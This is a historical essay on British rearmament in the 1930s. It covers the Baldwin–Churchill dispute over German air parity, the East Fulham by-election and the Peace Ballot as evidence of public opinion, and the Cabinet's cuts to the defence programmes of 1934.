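The disagreement was mostly about aircraft, because Germany could attack Britain directly only with bombers. On 8 March 1934 Baldwin promised that in air strength Britain would "no longer be in a position inferior to any country within striking distance". Germany officially had no air force then, so the promise applied at least as much to France. In November 1934 Baldwin repeated it for Germany in particular. Churchill read the March promise back to him in the debate of November 1936, as Hansard records.

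Baldwin did not say on either occasion what he would count. An air force's first-line strength is the number of aircraft in squadrons that are ready to fight. It also keeps spare aircraft to replace losses, and others for training and experiment, so its total is usually much larger. Two countries might have equal first lines while one had hardly any reserves. Baldwin also did not say whether he would compare Germany's air force with the squadrons in Britain or with the whole RAF, much of which was overseas. In May 1935 he admitted that it was "always difficult to know what parity is".

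### The debate of 28 November 1934

Churchill sent Baldwin his main points several days before the debate so that ministers could check them. According to Hansard (1934), he told the House that Germany already had an illegal air force that was "rapidly approaching equality with our own". If both countries kept to their existing programmes, he said, the German force would be at least as strong as the British by November 1935, nearly 50 per cent stronger by the end of 1936 and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He also said Germany had 200 to 300 fast mail and passenger aircraft that mechanics could turn into bombers in a few hours.

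Churchill had heard that ministers were putting off air-raid precautions to avoid frightening people. "It is much better to be frightened now than to be killed hereafter," he said.

Baldwin replied that he could not guarantee any German figure. His sources' estimates ranged from 600 military aircraft to no more than 1,000, and the French government had given a figure of 1,100. He stressed that these figures covered all German military aircraft. The RAF had 880 aircraft in the first line of its regular units alone, 560 of them in Britain, with a far larger number behind them. Auxiliary and reserve squadrons added 127 at home. He put Germany's real strength at less than half of Britain's strength in Europe.

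Baldwin then forecast that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent in Europe in a year's time if Germany did not accelerate its programme. He would not predict the position in 1937, but he thought Churchill's figures for that year "considerably exaggerated". He saw grounds for "very grave anxiety" about the future, but not for panic.

Churchill and Baldwin had similar information about Germany's current air strength. Six days earlier, Desmond Morton, who ran the government's Industrial Intelligence Centre, had written to Churchill. According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1934), Morton reported the French figure of 1,100, which included aircraft that Germany could rapidly convert, and gave his own estimate of 1,000 military aircraft. His estimate matched the top of the range Baldwin gave the House. In claiming near equality, Churchill seems to have compared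 this German total with Britain's first line, the error Baldwin warned MPs about.

Baldwin was right about the position that day. The official RAF history found that the secret German air force had no more than 584 operational aircraft in December 1934.

Baldwin's forecast was much weaker. He told the House that the German air budget had risen from 43 million Reichsmarks in 1932–33 to 210 million in the current year, and that the capacity of the German aircraft industry had grown greatly in six months. Yet his margin for 1935 assumed that Germany would build no faster than planned. Churchill assumed the same, but faster German building would only make his warning more urgent, while making Baldwin's reassurance worthless.

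### Hitler's claim and Baldwin's admission

In March 1935 Hitler told Sir John Simon, the Foreign Secretary, that Germany had reached parity with Britain in the air and was aiming at parity with France. German officials afterwards put their first line at 800 to 850 aircraft. This was close to the 880 that Baldwin had announced for the RAF's regular units at home and abroad, but well above the 580 first-line aircraft that TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN* (1935) reported as based in Britain. If the German figure was true, Britain had already lost parity at home.

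Hitler's claim to have reached air parity with Britain was almost certainly false. The official RAF history starts from Germany's 584 aircraft in December 1934 and an output of about 200 a month, which included trainers and civil machines. It concludes that Germany cannot have had more than 1,000 operational aircraft of all kinds in March 1935, when the RAF had at least 3,000, counting reserves. Hitler was either lying or comparing his total with Britain's first line. An unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare gives a lower German figure, about 500 aircraft with 200 in the first line, but it is a much weaker source.

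The Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, correctly told ministers that Britain was still well ahead of Germany in the air. Sir Robert Vansittart, the permanent head of the Foreign Office, distrusted their estimates, and the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. A ministerial sub-committee on air parity reported on 13 May, and Baldwin spoke in the Commons nine days later.

Baldwin still believed the figure he had given in November for Germany's existing aircraft, but he said his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong". None of his advisers, he said, had known how quickly Germany was speeding up production. They had heard plenty of rumours, but the only facts he could now give the House came from Hitler. Later accounts often blur the distinction between the two estimates, as Churchill did in November 1936 when he recalled Baldwin admitting an error about the "relative strength" of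 the two air forces.

The official RAF history calls Baldwin's confession "inaccurate and unnecessary". It points out that his November forecast had applied only if Germany did not accelerate its programme, and Germany had adopted a larger one in January. This reads his words correctly but is too lenient. An appendix to the same history, ibiblio's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, gives German output of combat aircraft as 840 in 1934 and 1,823 in 1935. Baldwin was right to admit that he had failed to foresee a very large increase.

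The remedy he announced was a home air force of about 1,500 first-line aircraft by March 1937, to match what the government thought France had and Germany wanted. The Air Staff had asked for March 1939, because they believed that Germany would need two years after 1937 to make its new force ready for war, and that hurried growth would ruin the quality of their own. Here the politicians wanted to move faster than the professionals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of the voters led ministers to hold back experts who wanted more.

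### Churchill's sum of November 1936

Eighteen months later Churchill tested the parity promise against Inskip's count of 80 home squadrons. He assumed that every squadron had its full 12 aircraft and proper reserves, although Inskip had spoken of "skeleton squadrons". This gave a home first line of 960 aircraft. Churchill said Germany had at least 1,500, so he estimated that the British home force was about two-thirds the size of Germany's.

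Churchill also compared the number of RAF squadrons with the government's promise of 124 by the end of March 1937. The RAF had added fewer than one a week over the previous 32 weeks, and now had to add more than two a week for 20 weeks. He said that squadrons would have to form three times as fast as before, but by his own figures it was about two and a half times.

Churchill's figure of 960 for Britain's first-line strength is solid, but he gave no source for his German figure. Baldwin replied that the German estimate was "definitely too high", without offering another. In a March 1937 report in Papers Past, a correspondent put the German first line at no more than 1,200 and understood this to be very close to the Air Ministry's own estimate. If the German figure was 1,200, Britain had four-fifths of Germany's strength instead of two-thirds. Germany was ahead on either estimate, and Baldwin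 did not claim parity in his reply.

The correspondent also wrote that only a quarter of the German aircraft were up-to-date, high-performance types. Churchill had told the House that no German squadron had a machine designed more than three years earlier. Both statements can be true, since a recent design may still perform badly, but they leave very different impressions.

### Who was wrong, and when

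| Date and subject | Estimates at the time | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1934, total German military aircraft | Baldwin 600 to 1,000; Morton 1,000; French government 1,100 | 584 operational aircraft in December | Baldwin's lower figure was right and the rest were too high |
| March 1935, German first line | Hitler's officials 800 to 850 | At most 1,000 operational aircraft of all kinds | Too high; the Cabinet believed it and the Air Staff did not |
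| November 1936, German first line | Churchill at least 1,500; Air Ministry reportedly near 1,200 a few months later | No German return found | Unsettled |
| Forecast made in May 1935 for March 1937 | Air Staff 1,500, then two years of consolidation | 2,847 in August 1938 | Too low about later growth |

Churchill's forecasts are hard to check because the RAF's historians found no German strength return for any date between December 1934 and August 1938. He was wrong that Germany had nearly reached equality in the air in 1934, but right that it would overtake Britain and keep drawing away. By September 1939 the official history gives Germany 3,609 first-line aircraft, excluding transports, and the RAF 1,476 at home, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. It is doubtful that German strength was already "nearly double" Britain's in 1937, as he had predicted.

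Historians have also disputed the figure for 1939. Overy (1984) criticised Martin Gilbert for citing a German strength of 4,300 aircraft to support Churchill's predictions. Overy counted 2,893 serviceable first-line combat aircraft at the outbreak of war. That is still almost twice the RAF's home first line, even though the British figure includes any aircraft under repair.

### Why the estimates swung

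Secrecy caused much of the difficulty over German air strength. The League of Nations published the air strengths of other countries but had no entry for Germany, whose air force the Versailles treaty had banned. Churchill told the House in 1934 that British ministers had also been reluctant to state what they knew, because giving any figure would mean accusing a great power of breaking the treaty. Hitler's announcements of March 1935 made the subject somewhat less awkward. That month the British air attaché in Berlin wrote that he would no longer cause embarrassment if he happened to see a warplane. But reliable numbers remained scarce. *The German Air Force*, a 1939 article, observed that sending information about the force abroad was still a form of high treason in Germany, and that wild misstatements circulated instead.

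Guesses about industry were even less reliable than counts of aircraft. German factories built an average of 31 aircraft a month in 1933, 164 in 1934 and 265 in 1935, according to the appendix on ibiblio. An analyst who assumed in November 1934 that output would continue at that year's average would have expected just under 2,000 aircraft in 1935, but Germany built 3,183. Combat types rose from fewer than half of the aircraft built in 1934 to well over half in 1935, so the number of fighters and bombers rose faster than total production.

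British officers also judged Germany by their own standards. Baldwin explained in November 1934 that they thought a military pilot needed a year to learn to fly and more time to learn to fight, and a mechanic needed about three years, so a country that had been without an air force since the war would take a long time to build an efficient one. This argument was sensible and explains why the Air Staff expected the Germans to pause in 1937, but Hitler was willing to put aircraft into squadrons before the men and the reserves were ready.

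*The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), Wark's study of British intelligence, describes many misperceptions of German rearmament and finds that the intelligence services often fostered them. In Wark's account, the services underrated German rearmament until about 1936 and then overrated it until after Munich, partly because analysts surprised by Germany's earlier growth had become readier to believe the worst. The Air Staff kept planning for a worst case in which Germany would bomb Britain massively to force a quick surrender, although they knew little about whether Germany could do so.

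### What a minister could reasonably have believed

At the end of 1933, ministers had good reason to distrust Germany, because Hitler had just withdrawn it from the League of Nations and the Disarmament Conference. They had little reason to fear an early attack, since German factories had built no combat aircraft that year. Ministers could fairly think that Britain had time, but the Chiefs of Staff had told them that its forces were not in good order.

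By the end of 1934 he also knew that the Defence Requirements Committee considered Germany the main long-term danger, and that the German air budget was almost five times that of two years earlier. Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the RAF, had predicted in June that Germany might reach 2,000 aircraft, according to Weapons and Warfare. It was reasonable to reject Churchill's claim that Germany was close to equality, but much less reasonable to treat 1939 as a distant date. According to the official RAF history, a medium bomber normally took seven years to get from specification to service, and a heavy one eight. On that timetable, a new bomber for 1939 was already late when the committee reported.

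After May 1935, six months before the general election, no minister could claim to be unaware of German rearmament. Hitler claimed that Germany had already caught up with Britain in the air, while the Air Staff expected it to have about 1,500 first-line aircraft within two years. According to one history, people in Britain understood the Nazi threat only in a general way, which left them with a "sense of time" in hand. Some of the delay after 1933 may therefore have come from an honest belief that there was no hurry, which makes it harder to blame the voters for all of it.

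The committee's date proved almost exactly right, since war came in September 1939, but British planners misjudged how much Germany would build by then. The programme the Cabinet approved in February 1936 aimed for 1,736 first-line aircraft at home by March 1939, less than half the number Germany had that September.

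## How ministers judged the voters

Ministers had estimates of the German air force but nothing comparable for British opinion, because nobody in Britain yet ran regular polls. They had to work out what voters thought about arms from by-elections, newspapers, party resolutions, and the letters and deputations that reached their offices.

Baldwin also faced an electorate that no politician knew well. According to figures cited in Helen McCarthy's *Democratizing British Foreign Policy* (2010), the Reform Act of 1918 raised it from 7.7 million to 21.3 million, and the equal voting age of 1928 added 7.2 million more. Most of the people he had to persuade could not have voted before the First World War.

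Politicians therefore read a great deal into small signs. In February 1933 the Oxford Union, a student debating society, resolved by 275 votes to 153 that it would "in no circumstances fight for its King and Country", and newspapers treated the vote as evidence of what a whole generation thought. The by-election that Baldwin cited in his 1936 speech took place eight months later.

### The vote at East Fulham

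Sir Kenyon Vaughan-Morgan, the Conservative who had held East Fulham since 1922, died in August 1933. On 25 October Labour's John Wilmot won the seat, defeating the Conservative candidate, Alderman W. J. Waldron. Ceadel's *Interpreting East Fulham* lists the votes at four successive contests.

| Contest | Conservative | Labour | Liberal | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General election, 1929 | 15,130 | 13,425 | 5,551 | 66.8% |
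| General election, 1931 | 23,438 | 8,917 | 1,788 | 66.1% |
| By-election, October 1933 | 12,950 | 17,790 | none | 59.5% |
| General election, 1935 | 18,743 | 17,689 | none | 71.9% |

Baldwin told the Commons in 1936 that the government had lost by about 7,000 votes. The actual majority was 4,840, which was still startling after a Conservative lead of 14,521 two years before that defeat. The swing, the average of the Conservative loss and the Labour gain in vote share, was 29 percentage points.

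Any comparison with 1931, though, exaggerates Labour's gain. That election was held during a financial panic, just after the party had split, and Labour's vote in East Fulham fell by a third. *British Politics* (1933), a leader in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, pointed this out ten days after the by-election and preferred 1929 as the baseline. Measured from 1929, the swing was about ten points.

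Labour's vote fell by only 101 between the 1933 by-election and the 1935 general election, while the Conservative vote rose by 5,793 and the total number of votes by 5,692. Nearly 5,800 Conservatives may have stayed at home in 1933 and voted two years later. If all of them had voted for Waldron in the by-election, he would have won by 953.

The effect appears smaller when measured against 1929. Waldron got 2,180 fewer votes than Vaughan-Morgan did that year, and even with those votes he would have lost by 2,660. Missing Conservative votes therefore account for between 45 per cent of Wilmot's majority and all of it, depending on which general election one takes as normal. Both calculations use net totals, which don't show how many voters moved house, died, came of age or changed sides.

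Wilmot got 4,365 more votes than Labour's previous best, an increase that abstention cannot explain. The extra votes most likely came from the 5,551 people who had voted Liberal in 1929 and had no Liberal to vote for in 1933. If about four in five of them voted for Wilmot, they would account for the whole increase. A reporter for *The Times* had expected the Liberals to divide evenly. If those 4,365 votes had divided evenly, Wilmot's majority would have been fewer than 500, so the Liberals' preference for him may have accounted for nearly all of his majority.

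### Peace, housing and a weak candidate

The local Liberal association sent both candidates a questionnaire and, a week before polling day, recommended Wilmot because it regarded disarmament "as of vital importance". J. H. Greenwood, who had fought the seat for the Liberals in 1929 and 1931, spoke on disarmament from Wilmot's platforms and left Wilmot to deal with food prices and housing. Waldron attacked the League of Nations, which most Conservatives took care to praise. Germany had walked out of the Disarmament Conference in Geneva eleven days before the vote, so foreign affairs were in every newspaper.

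Waldron had many other troubles. He had been mayor of Fulham six times in the 1920s, and voters associated him with the 1931 wage cuts for the borough's staff. He owned local property when housing was a contentious issue, and Wilmot toured the borough's bad housing and contrasted it with the Conservative council's plans. Waldron's firm opposition to self-government for India had lost him the full support of Conservative headquarters. He then put out a leaflet attacking Wilmot's link with a shareholders' association, but the association protected small investors against fraud, so the attack helped Wilmot with middle-class voters. Labour sent Lansbury and most of its best-known speakers to campaign for Wilmot.

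The press reported both explanations. The Evening Post's *Labour Victory* (1933) printed a cable with the headline "Disarmament the issue" and Wilmot's claim that the British people demanded "no more war". It also quoted the Liberal *News Chronicle*, which considered peace the main issue but added that East Fulham had voted for "better houses, not bigger battleships". For many voters these were probably the same complaint, because if a government that had cut spending on the unemployed bought warships, people would ask how else it could have used the money.

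Richard Heller and Tom Stannage each published a detailed study of the campaign in 1971. Historians disagree over whether the international crisis or domestic grievances decided the result. Ceadel finds it most plausible that Waldron failed to bring out all the Conservatives while Wilmot brought out as many Labour voters as he could. He also argues that the Liberals largely backed Wilmot, mainly because of disarmament. This account is consistent with Baldwin's view that pacifist feeling helped defeat the government, but not with his claim that it lost the seat "on no issue but the pacifist".

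Wilmot was not a pacifist either, so voting for him did not mean opposing all use of force. Michael Pugh's *Pacifism and Politics in Britain, 1931–1935* (1980) describes him as a supporter of collective security who followed Hugh Dalton, one of Labour's firmest advocates of using force on behalf of the League. Wilmot did, however, call Waldron a warmonger, and he asked for general disarmament on the night he won.

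### Other by-elections

East Fulham was the worst of six bad results for the government within five weeks, and the only one in which it lost the seat. It was also the fourth seat Labour had gained in 24 by-elections since 1931. Two of the earlier gains, Wakefield and Wednesbury, came in 1932, before Hitler took office, so Labour was recovering before German rearmament could have been an issue.

The week after East Fulham, Labour gained more than 170 seats in municipal elections in England and Wales, compared with a net gain of twelve the year before. Labour's newspaper credited the gains to housing and social services, according to the Otago Daily Times. This is good evidence that domestic issues explain the East Fulham result, because voters also swung to Labour in these elections, where peace was hardly at stake since borough councils built houses but had no say over the air force.

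Labour took Hammersmith North, Upton and Swindon from the Conservatives in by-elections in 1934, and two Liverpool seats in 1935. The Conservatives held Putney in November 1934, but with a much smaller majority than the 8,521 they had won there in 1929, a bad year for them nationally.

It is much less clear whether the government would have lost a general election. Less than three weeks before the 1936 speech, Dalton wrote in the *New Statesman* that East Fulham had revealed a tide which "might easily have carried us to victory" if a general election had followed soon after. Baldwin's defenders can fairly cite this, since Dalton had no wish to help him, but Dalton was also praising his own party, and Wilmot was his ally.

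The by-election results up to October 1933 do not suggest a government about to fall. If it had lost seats across the country at the same rate, it would have kept well over 400 of its 550. But the worst results came at the end of that period, and Baldwin was thinking of an election in which the government asked for rearmament. None of these by-elections tested that, because no government candidate stood on such a programme. According to Baldwin, Waldron had made only a guarded reference to defence.

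### Pacifism and peace opinion

The people Baldwin called "pacifist" disagreed about whether Britain should ever fight. In *Pacifism in Britain*, Ceadel separates pacifism, the belief that war is always wrong, from what he calls "pacificism", the belief that war is sometimes necessary but that preventing it should come before other political aims. Unlike a pacifist, a pacificist could support the League's use of force, and might even support a larger British air force if the League needed one.

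Absolute pacifists were conspicuous because some were famous. Lansbury led the Labour Party, and Canon Dick Sheppard, a popular clergyman, asked men to send him a postcard renouncing war. The League of Nations Union, which campaigned for collective security, was a much larger movement, with 396,184 individual members at the end of 1934. It included Conservatives, and its president, Viscount Cecil, had been a minister under Baldwin in the 1920s.

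Pugh argues that the peace movement grew from a few small societies into a mass movement between Japan's attack on Manchuria and Italy's war on Abyssinia, but was less united than it appeared. Pacifists and supporters of sanctions disagreed over what the League should do to an aggressor, and their quarrels made it harder for the parties to settle their policies. Some people opposed rearmament for reasons other than pacifism. According to Chatham House, Clement Attlee, who succeeded Lansbury as Labour leader, feared that militarism could lead to fascism in Britain.

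A minister could have won over some of these voters. Those who refused all war would have voted against any rearmament programme, but those who wanted the League to stop aggressors might have accepted one that served the League. Baldwin counted them all as "pacifist" in 1936, which made the opposition look more solid than it was.

### The bomber speech of 1932

Baldwin himself had given voters one of the best-known arguments for disarmament. On 10 November 1932, the day before Armistice Day, he told the Commons that the man in the street should realise "there is no power on earth that can protect him from being bombed", and that "the bomber will always get through".

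Baldwin explained to MPs why bombers would be hard to intercept (Baldwin 1932, in *A Fear for the Future*). They would come over at 20,000 feet or higher, and to defend one large town, commanders would have to divide the sky around it into sectors, each of tens or hundreds of cubic miles. He asked MPs to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog, and to work out how many aircraft it would take to catch a few intruders there. He concluded that the only defence was offence, meaning that "you have got to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

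Baldwin wanted to abolish the world's air forces altogether, if governments could find a way to stop countries from turning airliners into bombers. He thought it futile to limit the size of aircraft or forbid the bombing of civilians, because a desperate country would break any such promise. He did not conclude that Britain should build more bombers, but in the meantime he opposed cutting the RAF from its existing low level, and said that any government that made no preparations would be guilty of "criminal negligence".

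Listeners who accepted Baldwin's argument had little reason to want a bigger air force, since it could not protect their families and could only kill other people's in return. The only course he described that offered real safety was abolishing bombers by treaty, and in November 1932 the conference that might have agreed to this was still sitting. The speech may therefore have strengthened the wish for disarmament that Baldwin later gave as his reason for waiting.

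Nobody measured opinion before and after the speech, so this remains a plausible guess. Baldwin expected the opposite reaction. He told the House that fear might deter people from war but was much more likely to make them want more arms, and in 1935 it seems to have done so. *The Air Panic of 1935* (2011) treats newspapers as the public's main source of information about bombing, and describes a scare that year, when news of German rearmament came out and the government greatly expanded the RAF. Fear of bombing could evidently strengthen the case for or against rearmament, depending on whether people still believed that a treaty was possible.

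Later writers have misread the speech. The editor of a reprint, *The Air Threat*, observes that air power enthusiasts used its famous line to promote the bomber, while Baldwin wanted tight limits on it. But the editor also claims that Baldwin opposed any build-up of air power throughout the 1930s, even though he announced an expansion of the RAF in July 1934.

### How the Peace Ballot worked

Campaigners, not the government, made the largest attempt to measure opinion in these years. In January 1934 the editor of the *Ilford Recorder*, a member of the League of Nations Union, organised a local vote in Ilford, on the edge of London, with about 500 volunteers. About 25,000 people answered. They voted by 21,532 to 3,954 for staying in the League, but by 18,498 to 5,898 against the part of the 1925 Locarno Treaty that bound Britain to help France or Germany if one attacked the other.

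Cecil decided to repeat the experiment across the country. A National Declaration Committee of 38 societies, including churches, women's organisations and peace groups, first met in April 1934 with Cecil in the chair. Labour and the Liberals gave official approval, while the Conservative Party left the decision to its local branches. The secretary, Dame Adelaide Livingstone, wrote the official history with two colleagues. *The Peace Ballot* (Livingstone, Johnston and colleagues, 1935) openly states that the first object was to "demonstrate" that the British people supported the League, and the organisers campaigned for that answer.

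More than half a million volunteers carried the forms from door to door, each visiting 30 to 40 houses and often calling several times. Every household received one form with room for six signatures, and anyone aged 18 or over could answer. The organisers published only totals, but people in the same house could see one another's answers. One volunteer in Maryport got a form from a housewife on the twentieth call, after telling her that all the neighbours had signed and were watching from their windows to see if she would. Livingstone and her colleagues present this as persistence, but such pressure is also a good reason to distrust the method.

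A committee member suggested polling only twenty or thirty typical districts, which would have been closer to a modern sample survey, but the committee rejected the idea as too cautious. In the full poll, people chose whether to answer, and turnout in complete constituencies ranged from 86.6 per cent in Montgomery, Wales, down to 7.8 per cent. The official history admits that the result in almost every area depended on the efficiency of the local committee and the number and ability of its canvassers.

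The first returns came in November 1934, and most districts finished in May 1935. Cecil announced the final result at the end of June. The organisers had hoped for four or five million votes and got more than eleven and a half million, about 38 per cent of everyone over 18. The table gives the totals from a sheet that the organisers inserted in the official history just before publication.

| Question | Yes | No | No answer | Yes, as share of all forms |
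|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Should Britain remain in the League? | 11,090,387 | 355,883 | 102,425 | 95.9% |
| 2. All-round reduction of armaments by international agreement? | 10,470,489 | 862,775 | 213,839 | 90.6% |
| 3. All-round abolition of military and naval aircraft by international agreement? | 9,533,558 | 1,689,786 | 318,845 | 82.5% |
| 4. Ban on making and selling arms for private profit, by international agreement? | 10,417,329 | 775,415 | 351,345 | 90.1% |
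| 5a. Should other nations combine to stop an aggressor by economic and non-military measures? | 10,027,608 | 635,074 | 855,107 | 86.8% |
| 5b. And, if necessary, by military measures? | 6,784,368 | 2,351,981 | 2,364,441 | 58.7% |

The organisers classed some answers as doubtful, from about 10,000 on question 1 to about 41,000 on question 5b. On question 5 they also let people write that they accepted the Christian pacifist position, and only 17,482 did so on military measures. Of those who returned a form, 59 per cent supported military sanctions. The usual claim of three in four counts only people who answered yes or no.

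### What the Ballot measured

Question 5b is the best evidence that peace opinion was not simply pacifism. Nearly three people voted yes to military measures for every one who voted no, and the no votes cannot all have come from pacifists. Readers who agreed with Lord Beaverbrook's *Daily Express* that Britain should keep out of Europe would also have voted no. The paper called the questionnaire the "Ballot of Blood" and told readers that signing would pledge their sons and husbands to fight wherever the League chose.

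However, the support for force was probably weaker than it looks. At Ilford only 24 per cent had accepted a specific British duty to fight for France or Germany. The national committee asked instead whether "the other nations" should combine against an aggressor, without mentioning British soldiers or naming any country. Livingstone and her colleagues remark with some satisfaction that the change turned a large majority against into large majorities in favour.

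At least 3.2 million people supported economic measures but did not vote yes to military ones. Conservative critics thought this was incoherent. A party note, which McCarthy quotes from Ceadel's study of the Ballot, called it "a policy of bluff while openly proclaiming it to be a bluff". They had a point, because a country that announced it would not fight gave an aggressor reason to put up with the sanctions.

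In July 1935, as Italy prepared to attack Abyssinia, the *Daily Express* tested how firm the Peace Ballot's support for military measures was. According to J. A. Thompson's *The Peace Ballot and the Public* (1981), the newspaper polled the Northwood district of Uxbridge, west of London, where 2,814 people had supported such measures in the Ballot and 775 had opposed them. It asked residents whether they were opposed to using the British army, under League orders, to fight the Italians, and 1,510 said yes while 119 said no. The result for a naval blockade was almost the same. The *Express* had loaded its questions at least as heavily as Cecil had, and fewer than half as many people answered. Still, such a large swing in the same district suggests that the wording mattered a great deal.

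None of the Ballot's questions were about rearmament, which is its largest gap for anyone interested in that subject. Questions 2 and 3 concerned cuts that every country would make together. Livingstone and her colleagues stress that the committee repeated "all-round" and "by international agreement" to make clear that it was not proposing one-sided disarmament. So a person could vote yes to all six parts and still want a stronger RAF if Germany refused to disarm. Question 3, on abolishing military aircraft, was close to what Baldwin had called for in 1932. The organisers later regretted leaving out the control of civil aviation, the difficulty he had dwelt on.

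Livingstone and her colleagues also claimed that support for military measures rose steadily during the Ballot, and hinted that events abroad were the reason. Support fell from about 81 per cent of yes and no answers in November, when the first 60,000 votes were in, to 70 per cent in late January. It then rose to over 74 per cent in May, a period that includes Hitler's announcements of March 1935. Different towns reported each month, so these changes may reflect which towns had finished more than anyone changing their mind.

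In Sheffield, where many people worked in armaments, voters in the Peace Ballot supported a ban on private arms manufacture by 126,268 to 16,525. This suggests that peace opinion was not confined to comfortable suburbs, and the result gives no sign that economic interest made the city keen on weapons. *The debate over rearmament in the north east of England* (Carroll, 1992) examines another region where rearmament would have meant jobs, in shipbuilding, steel and engineering.

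Historians disagree about what the Ballot proves. Churchill wrote after the war that it showed the British were willing to go to war in a righteous cause under the League, and Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician close to Cecil, thought the country would have stopped Mussolini by force. In his study of the Ballot, Ceadel describes a campaign that became a crusade against the government, which would explain why twice as many people voted as the organisers expected. He has some sympathy with the Conservative complaints about the questions.

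McCarthy approaches the Ballot as an experiment in democracy. *The British People and the League of Nations* describes the League of Nations Union's belief that any government would eventually yield to pressure from an informed public, and the Ballot put that belief into practice. At least 100,000 of the volunteers must have come from outside the Union, which had fewer than half a million members. According to Arming All Sides' *A Vote for Peace* (2014), a Miss Courtenay told Baldwin that the Ballot had appealed to women as a democratic process. Women under thirty had had the vote for only seven years. McCarthy's approach explains the enthusiasm better than looking only at the answers does, but it does not make the sample more representative.

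For a minister, the Ballot's most reliable finding was probably that more than eleven million adults would sign a paper in favour of the League. No party could risk insulting them, but the Ballot did not show whether they would vote for or against rearmament.

### What ministers made of the evidence

Ministers disagreed about the Ballot while it was under way. Simon, the Foreign Secretary, accused its organisers in the Commons of seeking a favourable answer "by hook or by crook". Others in the government publicly approved of it, including J. H. Thomas, the Dominions Secretary, and Sir Thomas Inskip, then Attorney-General. Inskip later took a post co-ordinating defence, a further sign that someone could support the Ballot and also want stronger forces.

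Cecil led a deputation to Baldwin on 23 July 1935. A week later an MP told the Commons that three out of every four voters had supported military sanctions, and asked whether the government would follow public opinion. Baldwin answered that some 6¾ million out of about 11½ million had said yes, according to Hansard (1935). His larger denominator lowered the figure to 59 per cent. He evidently knew what the numbers covered, and he can hardly have believed in July 1935 that everyone who wanted peace refused to fight.

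Baldwin and Central Office both thought pacifism had been the main issue at East Fulham, according to Pugh, who cites the papers of J. C. C. Davidson, one of Baldwin's closest political friends. Baldwin therefore did not invent this explanation for his 1936 speech. Central Office had some reason to prefer it, since it put less blame on the party's candidate and weak local organisation. But Baldwin seems to have believed it sincerely, and it gave him a reason to be cautious.

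It is harder to show that the motive governed what the Cabinet did. The government set up the Defence Requirements Committee within weeks of the by-election and expanded the RAF the following summer, when, by Baldwin's account, voters still opposed rearmament. *Covenants Without The Sword*, a study of opinion and defence policy between 1931 and 1935, finds that the public moved from opposing rearmament to approving it. It treats opinion as one of many influences on the timing and extent of rearmament, and concludes that ministers decided to rearm before the public would accept it. If that is right, Baldwin's speech exaggerated the voters' power over him, though ministers may still have asked for less than they wanted because of public opinion.

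It is also unclear whose opinion ministers had in mind. An Oxford thesis, *Perceptions of public opinion* (2000), uses evidence about the Cabinet's social habits to rethink the division between elite and mass opinion. Ministers met Conservative MPs, editors and party officials far more often than they met voters in Fulham, so when a minister said the public would not stand for something, he may have been repeating what he had heard from people much like himself.

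Ministers had no opinion polls to consult when the Cabinet adopted its full rearmament programme. *The impact of the First World War*, from the teaching site International School History, dates the first British polls to 1937, when Baldwin was in his last months as prime minister or had already retired. Mass-Observation, a research group that set out to record what ordinary people said and did, began work at about the same time. Historians have not relied on polls alone even for these later years. Horsler (2016), in *Cometh the Hour, cometh the nation*, used case studies of three areas to follow the public mood about Germany and defence from November 1937 to the outbreak of war.

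## How the Treasury and Cabinet limited the programmes

The sums that ministers approved, and the reasons they gave one another in private, are better evidence than Baldwin's 1936 speech of how much voters influenced rearmament. Between 1934 and 1938 the Cabinet cut or postponed most of the services' large requests. Public opinion was sometimes one of its reasons, but ministers argued much more about taxes, exports and how much industry could produce.

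### The first report, February 1934

The Defence Requirements Committee had orders to draw up a programme for Britain's "worst deficiencies", according to the 1935 review in The National Archives. It was not asked to plan how to win a war against Germany. Its members were the three Chiefs of Staff, Fisher for the Treasury, Vansittart for the Foreign Office, and Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary to both the Cabinet and the Committee of Imperial Defence. The Treasury therefore helped to write the programme, which the Chancellor later cut.

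The committee wanted the RAF to complete the 52 home squadrons that the government had approved in 1923. It thought these would be enough to meet the German threat if Britain were allied with France. At the time, British officials knew of 234 German military-type aircraft and another 65 under construction.

The committee kept the navy at the one-power standard. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938* explains that the committee also wanted enough extra ships to stop the strongest European navy from controlling Britain's home waters while the main fleet prepared for war in the Far East.

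According to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*, the committee proposed a small army expeditionary force for the Continent because German bombers flying from Dutch or Belgian airfields could reach the factories of the Midlands and the North. The Council on Geostrategy instead says the committee blocked a request for a four-division field army. The first account is more likely to be right, because the committee's report discussed the aircraft that would accompany an expeditionary force abroad. Ministers probably refused the request later.

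The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) puts the cost of the committee's programme at about £71 million over five years, on top of existing spending. In July 1934 Chamberlain told the Commons that the defence departments' estimates for the year, excluding pensions, came to £95.8 million (Hansard, 1934), so the programme would have raised annual spending by only about 15 per cent. The £71 million cannot have covered the replacement of old warships, since Postan puts the bill for renewing and modernising the fleet at £250–300 million over roughly the same period.

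### Chamberlain's revision

That summer ministers reduced the £71 million to about £50 million. The army lost the most, but the RAF got more squadrons than the committee had recommended. On 19 July Baldwin announced 41 new squadrons over five years, 33 of them for home defence (Hansard, 1934). This would increase the home force from 42 squadrons to 75, compared with the 52 the committee had asked for.

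The revision was mainly Chamberlain's work. His reasons are hard to separate because they all supported the same programme. He was still trying to end the slump, and the Treasury believed recovery depended on holding down spending and taxes.

Chamberlain also had his own ideas about strategy. Peter Bell's *Disarmament, Security and Defence Requirements* (1996) describes how he used news of Germany's illegal rearmament and of a chance for better relations with Japan to begin imposing his views on the Cabinet. The navy would not have to prepare for two enemies at once if diplomacy could keep the peace with Japan, and the army would not have to fight in France if bombers could deter Germany. Chamberlain may well have believed that both were possible, but these beliefs were also convenient for a Chancellor, because each removed the case for an expensive force.

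Ministers had reason to think that public opinion also favoured aircraft. In February 1934, less than four months after the East Fulham by-election, Lord Londonderry, the Air Secretary, proposed only two new home squadrons for the coming year and the rebuilding of two that existed on paper. He reminded the Cabinet that 74 per cent of London and provincial newspapers had supported its demand for air parity the previous November, and he feared "considerable criticism" of so small a programme "in other than pacifist quarters".

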